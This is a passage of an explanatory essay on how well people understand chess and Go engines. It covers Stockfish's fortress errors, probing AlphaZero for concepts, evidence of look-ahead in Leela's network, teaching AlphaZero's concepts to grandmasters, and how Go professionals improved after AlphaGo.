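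This happens because the search scores each line by evaluating the position at its end, and White still has the extra pieces in every one of those positions. If they all score +9, minimax returns +9 whether the search looks 10 plies ahead or 30. A human player stops calculating because she can see that nothing will ever change. Stockfish's search has no such step, so it keeps returning +9 until a line reaches the 100 plies that make a draw under the fifty-move rule. If the search looks 40 plies ahead, it can first find the draw after about 30 moves of shuffling. The program also shrinks its scores towards zero as the fifty-move limit approaches, so the score should start to fall somewhat earlier.

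Someone who knows this can predict that Stockfish will misjudge such a position, roughly how long the error will last and what will correct it. But the prediction depends on knowing that the network counts extra pieces as an advantage even when they are stuck. People know this from the network's scores, not from its weights.

Stockfish's developers have long known about fortresses. According to a commenter on the post, they didn't fix the problem earlier because every change has to pass Fishtest, fortresses are rare, and detecting them didn't win enough extra games to justify more complicated code. The commenter thought it would be easy to make a version that handled fortresses properly but played slightly worse overall. If so, the weakness survived because of how the developers choose changes, and studying the network would not have revealed this.

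The Stockfish team reports that version 18 can "evaluate fortresses significantly better than previous versions", partly because it adjusts its scores using patterns that it finds during the search. But Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) reprints a developer's note from May 2026 about a game in which the latest development version still seemed to misjudge a fortress. Since version 16.1, Stockfish had saved time by using a second, smaller network when a large difference in material made a position look easily decided. A fortress can be a draw despite such a difference, and in this game Stockfish used the smaller network for every position.

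Stockfish 19 no longer has the small network, which removes that cause. Its developers say that it plays better in positions where the small network did badly, but they don't claim that it recognises fortresses in general. The search still relies on a score at the end of each line, so someone can probably construct a blocked position that fools it. The developer who explained the May failure could do so without knowing what either network computes, because the rule that chose between them was in ordinary code that he could read.

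### What people understand about the search and the evaluation

People wrote the search, so they know how it was made and which algorithm it runs. They can look for the reasons for a move by searching again, as Deep Blue's team did, but modern pruning makes the answers less satisfying. According to the FAQ, Stockfish 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per ply in a search to depth 50. That comes to about 640 million positions, which a search that tried 30 moves every time would reach in less than six plies. Stockfish keeps the number this low by discarding more than 90 per cent of moves, so it sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would find. It may have missed the mating move because a pruning rule discarded it, which isn't a reason a chess player would recognise. People can predict this kind of failure from the code, but they can't predict most of Stockfish's moves.

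People know at least as much as before about how the evaluation was made. The developers have automated the training so that others can reproduce it. They also know every arithmetical step the network performs, but those steps would be the same if the weights were random and the scores useless. Knowing the steps therefore doesn't explain how the network distinguishes good positions from bad ones.

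The greatest loss is the ability to explain a single score. A programmer could once break a score down into 13 named parts. Now she can remove a knight from the position, run the network again and see that the score falls by 4.1, but the network has no named parts to show whether the knight mattered because it was defending the king or attacking a pawn. She can repeat the experiment with other pieces and form a theory, much as she would with a human player who couldn't explain his intuition.

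The effects of a change are hard to predict in both versions. If a developer changes one weight in the network's column for a king on g1 and a knight on f3, she knows that it can affect only positions with those two pieces on those squares, but she doesn't know whether the scores of those positions will become more accurate. With the old evaluation, she would at least have had an opinion about that. In either case, she would have had to run a test on Fishtest to find out whether the program played better.

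## What has been found inside chess networks?

Removing a knight shows how far a network's score falls without it, but not the steps that led to the score. Researchers have looked for such steps in the networks of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which, unlike Stockfish's network, suggest moves as well as score positions.

### How AlphaZero and Leela choose a move

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that became stronger than any human at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free engine that volunteers built on the same principle.

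In both engines, a neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy is a probability for each legal move. The value is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The engines use both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, which examines far fewer positions than Stockfish's alpha-beta search. It starts again and again from the position on the board. Each time, it follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated, runs the network there, and adds the value to a running average for every move on the way. Each of these passes is a visit. A simplified version of the rule for choosing which move to follow is

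priority = average value + probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

Here is an example with invented numbers, after 100 visits:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook move | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Bishop move | 0.3 | 16 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Queen move | 0.1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The next visit goes to the queen move, although the network gave it a probability of only 10 per cent. If its average stays high, it will overtake the rook move. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

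During training, AlphaZero's search made 800 visits before each move. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights to bring the policy closer to each move's share of the visits and the value closer to the result of the game. The network therefore learned to predict the outcome of a search, much as Stockfish's first networks did.

People wrote the search and can read its code, so most research is on the network alone. AlphaZero uses a convolutional network with 20 layers and 16,384 activations after each layer. Leela's recent networks are transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each of the 64 squares has its own list of activations, and components called attention heads carry information from one square to another. *Chessformer* (2026) describes this design and reports that it made Leela more than 100 Elo stronger.

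### Reading a concept with a probe

AlphaZero was trained without being given concepts such as king safety or passed pawns. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the network had come to represent such concepts anyway. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, was a co-author.

They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. "Bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on light squares and another on dark squares, and 0 otherwise. A probe then tries to calculate this number from the activations after one layer:

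*g* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*.

The *z*s are the activations. The *w*s and *b* belong to the probe. The researchers train them on example positions while keeping the chess network's weights fixed. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe turns *g* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*)).

Suppose a layer had only two activations, one equal to 1 when the player has a light-squared bishop and the other equal to 1 when he has a dark-squared one. A probe with weights of 10 and 10 and a *b* of −15 gives *g* = 5 when he has both bishops, or a probability of 99 per cent. With one bishop, *g* is −5 and the probability is below 1 per cent. If no activation carried any information about bishops, no choice of weights would work.

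A probe with 16,384 weights might latch on to accidental patterns in its examples. McGrath and colleagues therefore penalised large weights, which forces most of them to zero, and tested each probe on positions it had not seen. For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probe by

*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

If the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe gives 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5. The squared differences between the true values and their average add up to 2, so *r*² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0.

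All the information in a network's activations was already in its input, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the input. If a probe does better on a later layer than on the input, the network has gathered scattered information into a form that a simple sum can use. The review in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that this happened with the bishop pair, which was clearest in the middle to late layers near the end of training.

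### Which concepts did AlphaZero's network contain?

McGrath and colleagues took their concepts from the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8 and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and repeated this for every layer and at many stages of a million-step training run.

Many of the concepts were readable. The best-known result is for Stockfish 8's total score. Its *r*² was very low early in training and began to climb only after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, it rose above 0.75 after ten layers of the network. Many other concepts became easier to read at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

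Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate became more accurate through the network's layers, which suggests that it computes at least some of the opponent's next moves. But probes for threats in general, for the difference in material and for Stockfish's "imbalance" term were most accurate in an early layer and much less accurate in later ones. The network may use these quantities in an intermediate step and then discard them, or it may keep them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

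Other concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to read from any layer. That could be a fault of the probes, because pawns are numerous and the penalty on weights makes it hard for a probe to use many squares at once. But a probe could read a player's piece count from every layer, and even from the input, so that result isn't evidence of what the network has learned.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's score. In all 12 cases where the probe's score was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out a capture like this because its search follows captures to the end. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to account for the capture.

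### Piece values and openings

A probe shows what someone can read from the network, but not how the network scores a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted a formula to the value output *v*:

*v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₅*d*₅ + *b*).

Each *d* is the difference between the two sides' counts of one type of piece (pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens), and tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and +1. After 128,000 steps, the fitted weights had settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. AlphaZero's makers had not programmed these values into it.

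They then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Kramnik had come to a similar view before he saw these results, by comparing games between versions of the network from different stages of training. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the next big improvement was in king safety.

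The same paper reports that DeepMind's researchers trained the network four times, starting from different random weights. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of the networks gave about 90 per cent of their probability to a knight move, while the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Grandmasters consider both replies sound, but nobody could have predicted from the training program which one a particular network would give the higher probability.

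McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns that nobody had named in advance. They approximated the activations in each layer as mixtures of 36 recurring patterns, 720 in all. One in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Another, in the first layer, showed diagonal moves of up to three squares. Later layers extended these diagonals, as expected in a convolutional network, where each step combines only neighbouring squares. Most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained, and the team describes its results as far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero.

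### Do human concepts fade in later layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the later layers of a strong chess network become less and less like human thought. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights and 18 layers, which other researchers had trained on Stockfish's evaluations to play without search.

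The researchers probed the network for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes had to tell positions with a concept from positions without it, so guessing would be right half the time. In layers 2 and 5, the best method was right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 per cent, so the probes could barely detect some of the concepts.

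They also used Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. Strong players labelled 240 positions for them. The table gives the best method's results with probes trained on ordinary chess.

| Concept | Tested on ordinary chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
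| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The drops in the table are smaller, from 4 to 11 percentage points. They may also have come from the probes, which had been trained only on ordinary positions. Training the probes on Chess960 didn't help much, but there were only 40 positions for each concept, which is very few for a probe with 1,024 weights.

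The fading across layers is better supported, since all three of their probing methods showed it. But they tested only four layers of one network, and they report no comparison with the raw input or an untrained network. The network may also still rely on human concepts despite the fading. An early layer might work out which knights have outposts, and later layers might keep only the effect on the choice of move, just as someone adding up a restaurant bill no longer needs the price of each dish once she has the total.

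### A readable concept may not be a used one

A probe can find a concept in a network that doesn't use it. For example, a network might have two activations, *a* for material and *m* for mobility, and output 2*a*. A probe could read mobility perfectly from *m*, even though changing *m* would never change the output. Real networks might compute unused quantities like this as by-products. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the concept. A player with more mobile pieces is often ahead in material, so a probe for mobility could do fairly well on a network that represented only material.

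Pálsson found that a concept's readability in Stockfish's network is only moderately correlated with its importance. This suggests that, in practice, a list of concepts ranked by probe accuracy is a poor guide to what drives the network's play.

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Researchers could test for causation by changing a concept and seeing what happens, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen can't move without exposing its king to check, removing the threat to the queen also changes other things about the position. Researchers can change the network's activations directly instead, but this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

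### Does Leela's network look ahead?

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used changes of this kind to study Leela's network with the search switched off. Networks like this play well without search. A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network had ratings above 2600 on Lichess, well below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Such a network might play this well by recognising types of position in which certain moves tend to work, or by working out some of the moves to come.

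The researchers needed positions that recognition alone was unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those in which a tiny network with 390,000 weights gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They kept a puzzle only if the large network, which has 109 million weights, gave each of the solver's moves at least 50 per cent. The opponent's reply also had to be obvious enough for the tiny network to find. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained.

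In one position, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should have some representation of the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

To find it, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They altered the position slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, so that the knight move no longer worked. They ran the network on the altered position and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square, after one layer, with the saved ones. If the probability of the knight move fell sharply, that square had held information the network needed at that point. They chose alterations that changed the large network's move but had little effect on the tiny network's, to avoid ones that made the knight move bad for an obvious reason.

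In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the late layers, it was g6, where the knight lands, as expected, since the network calculates a move's probability from its starting and landing squares. But in the middle layers, h4, where the rook lands, became very important, although the knight move does not involve it.

The pattern held across the puzzles. Replacing the activations on the landing square of the solver's second move, after layer 10, divided the odds of the correct first move by about 6.6 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. In each puzzle, 61 squares had no special role. Replacing the activations on the most important of these would on average have reduced a probability of 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

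### How information travels between the squares

An attention head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which set how much information each square receives from each other square. Jenner and colleagues found one head in layer 12 that often carries information from the landing square of the solver's second move to the landing square of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example). In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, setting the entry for this pair of squares to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5, enough to lower its probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had much less effect.

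They also identified 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, the rook heads could compute which squares the rook will attack from h4. The researchers blocked information leaving this square through the heads for the matching type of piece, but left the network able to represent the move itself. They ran this test on puzzles with longer solutions, and in 60 per cent of them the odds of the correct first move fell by a factor of at least 4.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

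Finally, they trained a probe to find the solver's second move from the activations on pairs of squares. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The gap shows that most of the probe's accuracy came from what the network had learned in training. The paper sometimes gives the 92 per cent figure for the whole move and sometimes for its landing square alone.

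### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

A sceptic could say the network has memorised combinations. After seeing many knight sacrifices followed by a rook mate, it might store the pattern, including the rook's square, without working out any sequence of moves. The probe can't rule this out, because it would find h4 either way. The experiment with the piece-movement heads is harder to explain this way, since recalling a memorised pattern shouldn't depend on what the rook will attack from its new square. But it might depend on that if the network uses those heads to check whether the pattern fits.

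Jenner and colleagues did not work out the network's algorithm. They tested only whether the network represents one line of play, not whether it compares several, which is what they would call search. They also don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. In 83 per cent of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, most of the effects were weaker. The head in layer 12 also behaved differently there, and its single entry mattered less than the other 4,095 together.

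Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) present the most serious published challenge in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They accept that the network looks ahead but show that the result doesn't always determine the move. They studied the same network by checking which move it would play if it stopped after each layer, removing the contributions of all later layers and passing the activations to the part that produces the policy.

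In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first after an intermediate layer but ranked a different move first in its final output. Using filters like those of Jenner's team, the researchers found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles led to checkmate. The solution usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network's final choice was a quiet move.

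Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and tested further heads that Diogo Cruz had identified in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). The landing square of the solver's second move was again unusually important, and a probe identified that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the solved puzzles. The network still represented the winning line but chose another move.

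They think the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations after layer 13 so that the network put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. This recovered 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with 519 newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes, but it doesn't show that the shift only recovered solutions the network had already found. With the shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles it had previously not solved after any layer. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a push towards aggressive moves would probably help even where the network had found no solution.

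When Sandmann's team ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target was not at fault either. Such positions are probably too rare in Leela's training games to correct a habit that works well in ordinary positions.

Jenner's team has shown that information about a future move affects the network's choice in difficult puzzles. Sandmann's team has confirmed this and shown that other preferences can outweigh it. Neither team has shown that the network searches, in the sense of comparing different lines. The evidence against search is mostly the lack of evidence for it, which is weak because these experiments looked at only one line in each position.

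### Tracing a single move

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow the computation through the whole of BT4, a newer Leela network. Single units rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers trained simpler replacements for the network's layers, in which only a few components, called features, are active at a time. Three chess players rated how consistently features and single units responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two kinds of features averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while single units averaged 2.05.

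The main example is a position in which White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there. Without search, the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, lower than the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture.

Lin and colleagues found three features that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this information lowered the probability of the mating move to 23.4 per cent. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. It was inactive on h7 because a knight stands between Black's rook and the pawn on that square. Switching it on for h7 lowered the probability to 9.3 per cent, as one would expect if the network now treated the pawn as defended.

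They also trace the network's hesitation to too much weight on defence, much as Sandmann's team does for the forgotten puzzles. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 per cent. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it on g2 had almost the same effect.

This comes much closer to giving the reasons for a move than any probe can. A comparison of the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves in a position found that the two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent on average. The network therefore seems to process different moves side by side. That would be useful for comparing lines, but it doesn't show that the network searches by following each move with a reply and then comparing the results.

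### How much of the play do these findings explain?

None of these papers measures what share of a network's moves its findings explain. The 92 per cent from Jenner's probe applies only to selected puzzles that the network solved, and the *r*² of 0.75 measures how well people can read Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations, not how well they can predict AlphaZero's moves. A better test would be to write a program containing only the identified mechanisms and count how often it chose the network's move, but the known mechanisms leave too many gaps for anyone to do this.

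Counting the parts that have been explained shows roughly how much is still unknown. Jenner's team assigned a role to 79 of the 360 attention heads in their network, or 22 per cent, but knowing that a head connects squares a knight's move apart doesn't show what information it carries. Lin and colleagues list 21 features with a tested description, while their numbering of features in a single layer goes above 16,000. Some of the descriptions also cover only part of what a feature does. One rule describes a feature that concerns mate threats by the enemy queen. It was correct in 67 per cent of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10 per cent of the cases that fitted the rule.

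Researchers also understand the later layers least, though these add the most to playing strength. When Sandmann's team made the layers of Leela's network play each other, the rating rose from 1082 after layer 10 to 2268 at the end, so more than half of the final rating came from the last four layers. Some of the difference may arise because the output part was never trained to read the earlier layers. In AlphaZero, most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

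A reasonable guess is that people can describe less than a tenth of what such a network computes in enough detail to reproduce it. They can say much more about what kinds of information it uses, and for a few positions they can show which information made it prefer one move to another. They can also predict some of its mistakes. Someone who has read Sandmann's paper would expect Leela's network, without search, to choose a quiet move over a winning sacrifice, and the full engine to find the sacrifice if it had enough time.

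## Can people learn what chess networks know?

Players already knew most of the concepts that researchers have found in chess networks, such as king safety. This is partly because someone has to define a concept before training a probe to read it. But a network that plays better than any human may also use concepts that no human has, and a probe can't find those.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They assumed, as researchers who use probes do, that a weighted sum of activations can pick out a concept, but they had no list of concepts to start from.

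### Finding a concept without a name

They took their examples from AlphaZero's search, which prefers one line of play in each position and rejects others. If the preferred line follows a plan, the idea behind the plan should be more strongly present along that line than along a rejected one. They therefore looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

after every move. Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations after the same number of moves in the preferred and the rejected line. The dot stands for a weighted sum of the activations, like the one a probe calculates. Many lists of weights can pass this test, so they chose the one whose weights have the smallest total, ignoring minus signs. This tends to set most of the weights to zero.

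The example below uses three activations instead of 16,384, and its numbers are invented. It requires a gap of at least 1, because a list of zeros would pass if there were no minimum.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 4, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 0 |
| After two moves | 2, 6, 3 | 3, 4, 2 | −1, 2, 1 |

The second activation is 2 higher in the preferred line after one move and after two, so a weight of 0.5 on it and zero on the others gives a gap of exactly 1 each time. The first activation doesn't help because it is higher in the preferred line after one move but lower after two. Nobody has to know what the second activation stands for to calculate these weights.

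Some plans consist of avoiding something, such as losing a piece. For these, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

They also used only positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, so the network probably learned the ideas behind these moves late in training. They looked mainly at the network's late layers. Lomasov and colleagues had trouble reading human concepts from the late layers of a different chess network.

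### Is it new, and can anyone learn it?

A list of weights found this way might describe an idea that every player knows, or fit only the position it came from. Schut and colleagues used two tests to remove such cases.

For the first stage, the researchers collected other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's preferred line after every move. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained this "student" to match the finished network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

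In the reported results, the first student learned much faster than the second. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played new examples as well as a network that had trained against itself for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. But it also improved more than the second student on random positions, so it learned something more general than the one concept from the examples.

The second test was for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in which the network's activations vary across grandmasters' games, did the same for AlphaZero's games, and checked which set could better reproduce the concept's weights. Suppose the weights are 0, 3 and 4. If only the first two activations vary across grandmasters' games, the closest those directions can come is 0, 3 and 0, with a squared error of 4² = 16. If the second and third vary across AlphaZero's games, those directions can reproduce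 the weights exactly. The researchers kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games did better however many were used, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 concepts would pass both tests.

A concept that passes may still be known to people, since grandmasters may understand ideas that they rarely get to use in a game. The weights also came from AlphaZero's own games, so they would probably fit those games somewhat better from the start.

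### The trial with four grandmasters

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous.

In the first phase, each player chose a move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and the lines behind them. In the third, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first and third phases. The players never learned which positions shared a concept, and nobody described the concepts to them. Been Kim, one of the researchers, said in her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that the team used no explanation methods and so avoided their failures.

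| Player | Agreed with AlphaZero before | Agreed with AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Each grandmaster studied different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose for eight of these, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Because only one grandmaster studied each concept, the trial can't show whether others could learn a concept that one of them learned.

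Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far luck might have shifted the average) of 0.12. That standard error is too small to fit their other results if each concept counts once. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and worsened on two, for a total gain of 11 positions, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, rather than the seven implied by the published figure. Luck is still not a likely explanation, but the result is much less secure than reported.

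### Bishop to e3 or bishop to g5?

In one position from the first phase, White had to decide where to put a bishop on move 9. The grandmaster chose e3, which brings the bishop into play and helps control the centre, as textbooks recommend. AlphaZero chose g5. Black can drive the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

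Suppose Black castles. White's knight takes a knight on d4, a pawn takes back, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black then moves his other knight to g4, which opens a line for his bishop to attack the queen. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6.

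Schut and colleagues say that White is better at the end of this line because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be lost. The move to g5 therefore makes the queen sacrifice possible four moves later.

Players can follow this explanation once they have seen the line. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a move as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". In another position illustrating the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move. The grandmaster said it kept out an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance in front of White's own king, which the player called "not natural".

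The player who studied this concept improved from solving none of four positions to solving two of four, but it is hard to say what the player learned. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They compared the concept's weights with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, which would fit many chess plans. Kim said she spent hours, if not days, trying to understand this one concept. John Roycroft faced a similar problem with his endgame database, which gave him correct moves but no names for the ideas behind them.

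### Did they lack the concept or miscalculate?

The Lichess post's author doubts how much the grandmasters learned, arguing that players often see a familiar idea in a position but reject the move because they miss something in the lines that follow or weigh two ideas wrongly. AlphaZero may simply have calculated better.

This is persuasive for the bishop move. Provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. To choose g5 for AlphaZero's reason, a player has to find the queen sacrifice and judge its outcome correctly with the pawn on h6 and with it on h7, which is mostly calculation. The post also gives a simpler reason for the move, one a grandmaster could understand without any new concept. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights and prepare to advance the f-pawn, and that advance is weaker once the h-pawn is on h6.

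Still, knowledge and calculation are hard to separate. No one can calculate every line, so players rely on their ideas to decide which ones to look at. Someone who has just seen AlphaZero give up a queen for a long-term advantage is more likely to consider the next queen sacrifice. This could be real learning even if the idea was familiar.

### Did they learn the concepts or the test?

The trial had no control group, although the experiment with student networks had something like one. A fair control group would have been equally strong players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions between the two tests. If they had improved as much, the improvement would not have depended on the particular concepts.

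Players could have improved without learning any concept, just by avoiding the most natural move. The researchers had selected positions that were difficult even for a slightly weaker AlphaZero, and the second phase showed the players that the natural move was often wrong. Suppose each position has three plausible moves, and AlphaZero plays the most natural one in 25 per cent of positions. A player who always picks the natural move scores 25 per cent. A player who never picks it, and guesses between the other two, scores 37.5 per cent. That gain of 12.5 percentage points is more than half of the improvement in the trial.

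Schut and colleagues accept that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. They reply, reasonably, that players of this strength look for such moves anyway, but the same players found AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time in the first phase. The researchers also note that some positions were harder than others and that players may have overthought some of them. Each test had four positions per concept, so one easy position could raise a score by 25 percentage points.

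The researchers call the trial a proof of concept, which is about right. The players came to agree with AlphaZero more often, but the trial doesn't show how much of this was due to the concepts.

### The right move for the wrong reason

A player can agree with an engine's move without understanding the reason for it. In their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues therefore asked players to write down their thinking, and counted a correct move with the wrong reasoning as an error. This should have excluded many lucky guesses, though someone still had to judge whether a player's summary matched the point of a complicated line.

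A stricter test would change the position. In the bishop example, a player could see two versions of the position before the queen sacrifice, one with Black's pawn on h6 and one with it on h7. A player who understood the reason for the sacrifice would make it only with the pawn on h6, while one who had learned only that AlphaZero tends to give up its queen would make it in both. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future research, in which players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

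Even a player who passed would have learned more about chess than about AlphaZero. The line with the queen sacrifice comes from AlphaZero's search, so it is probably part of why the program moved its bishop to g5. But the player would not know how the network evaluated the final position as good for White. The player might get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, which is understanding in the fourth sense and, for a few moves, in the third.

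### Go players after AlphaGo

A much larger, unplanned experiment began in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Professionals could soon study with superhuman programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened to their play, using 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021.

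Researchers rated each move by comparing it with the one a superhuman program would have played. If the program gives a player a 52 per cent chance of winning after its own move and 49 per cent after the player's, the player's move is 3 percentage points worse. The ratings required 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for every move. The researchers found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared.

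This method counts a move as better if the program rates it higher. If players copied one of the program's errors, such as KataGo's neglect of ring-shaped groups, their scores under this method would rise. But the programs beat every professional in normal games, so their evaluations of most moves are the best available.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises two other studies that support the same conclusion. In one, the quality of players' moves hardly changed until a free program of the new kind came out in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones. The other study, unlike the grandmaster trial, had a comparison group. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence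 that the programs caused the improvement.

### Memorised moves or better judgement?

Go players could have improved just by memorising the programs' moves, especially in the opening, where the same positions often recur. They certainly copied some moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor.

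They also played more moves that nobody had played before. According to *AI makes humans better*, a Go forum post relaying a news report on research by Shin's team, 62 per cent of games included new strategies in 2016 and 88 per cent did in 2018. Shin and colleagues found that new moves became associated with better decisions. These findings don't rule out memorisation, because a move copied from a program counts as new the first time a human plays it.

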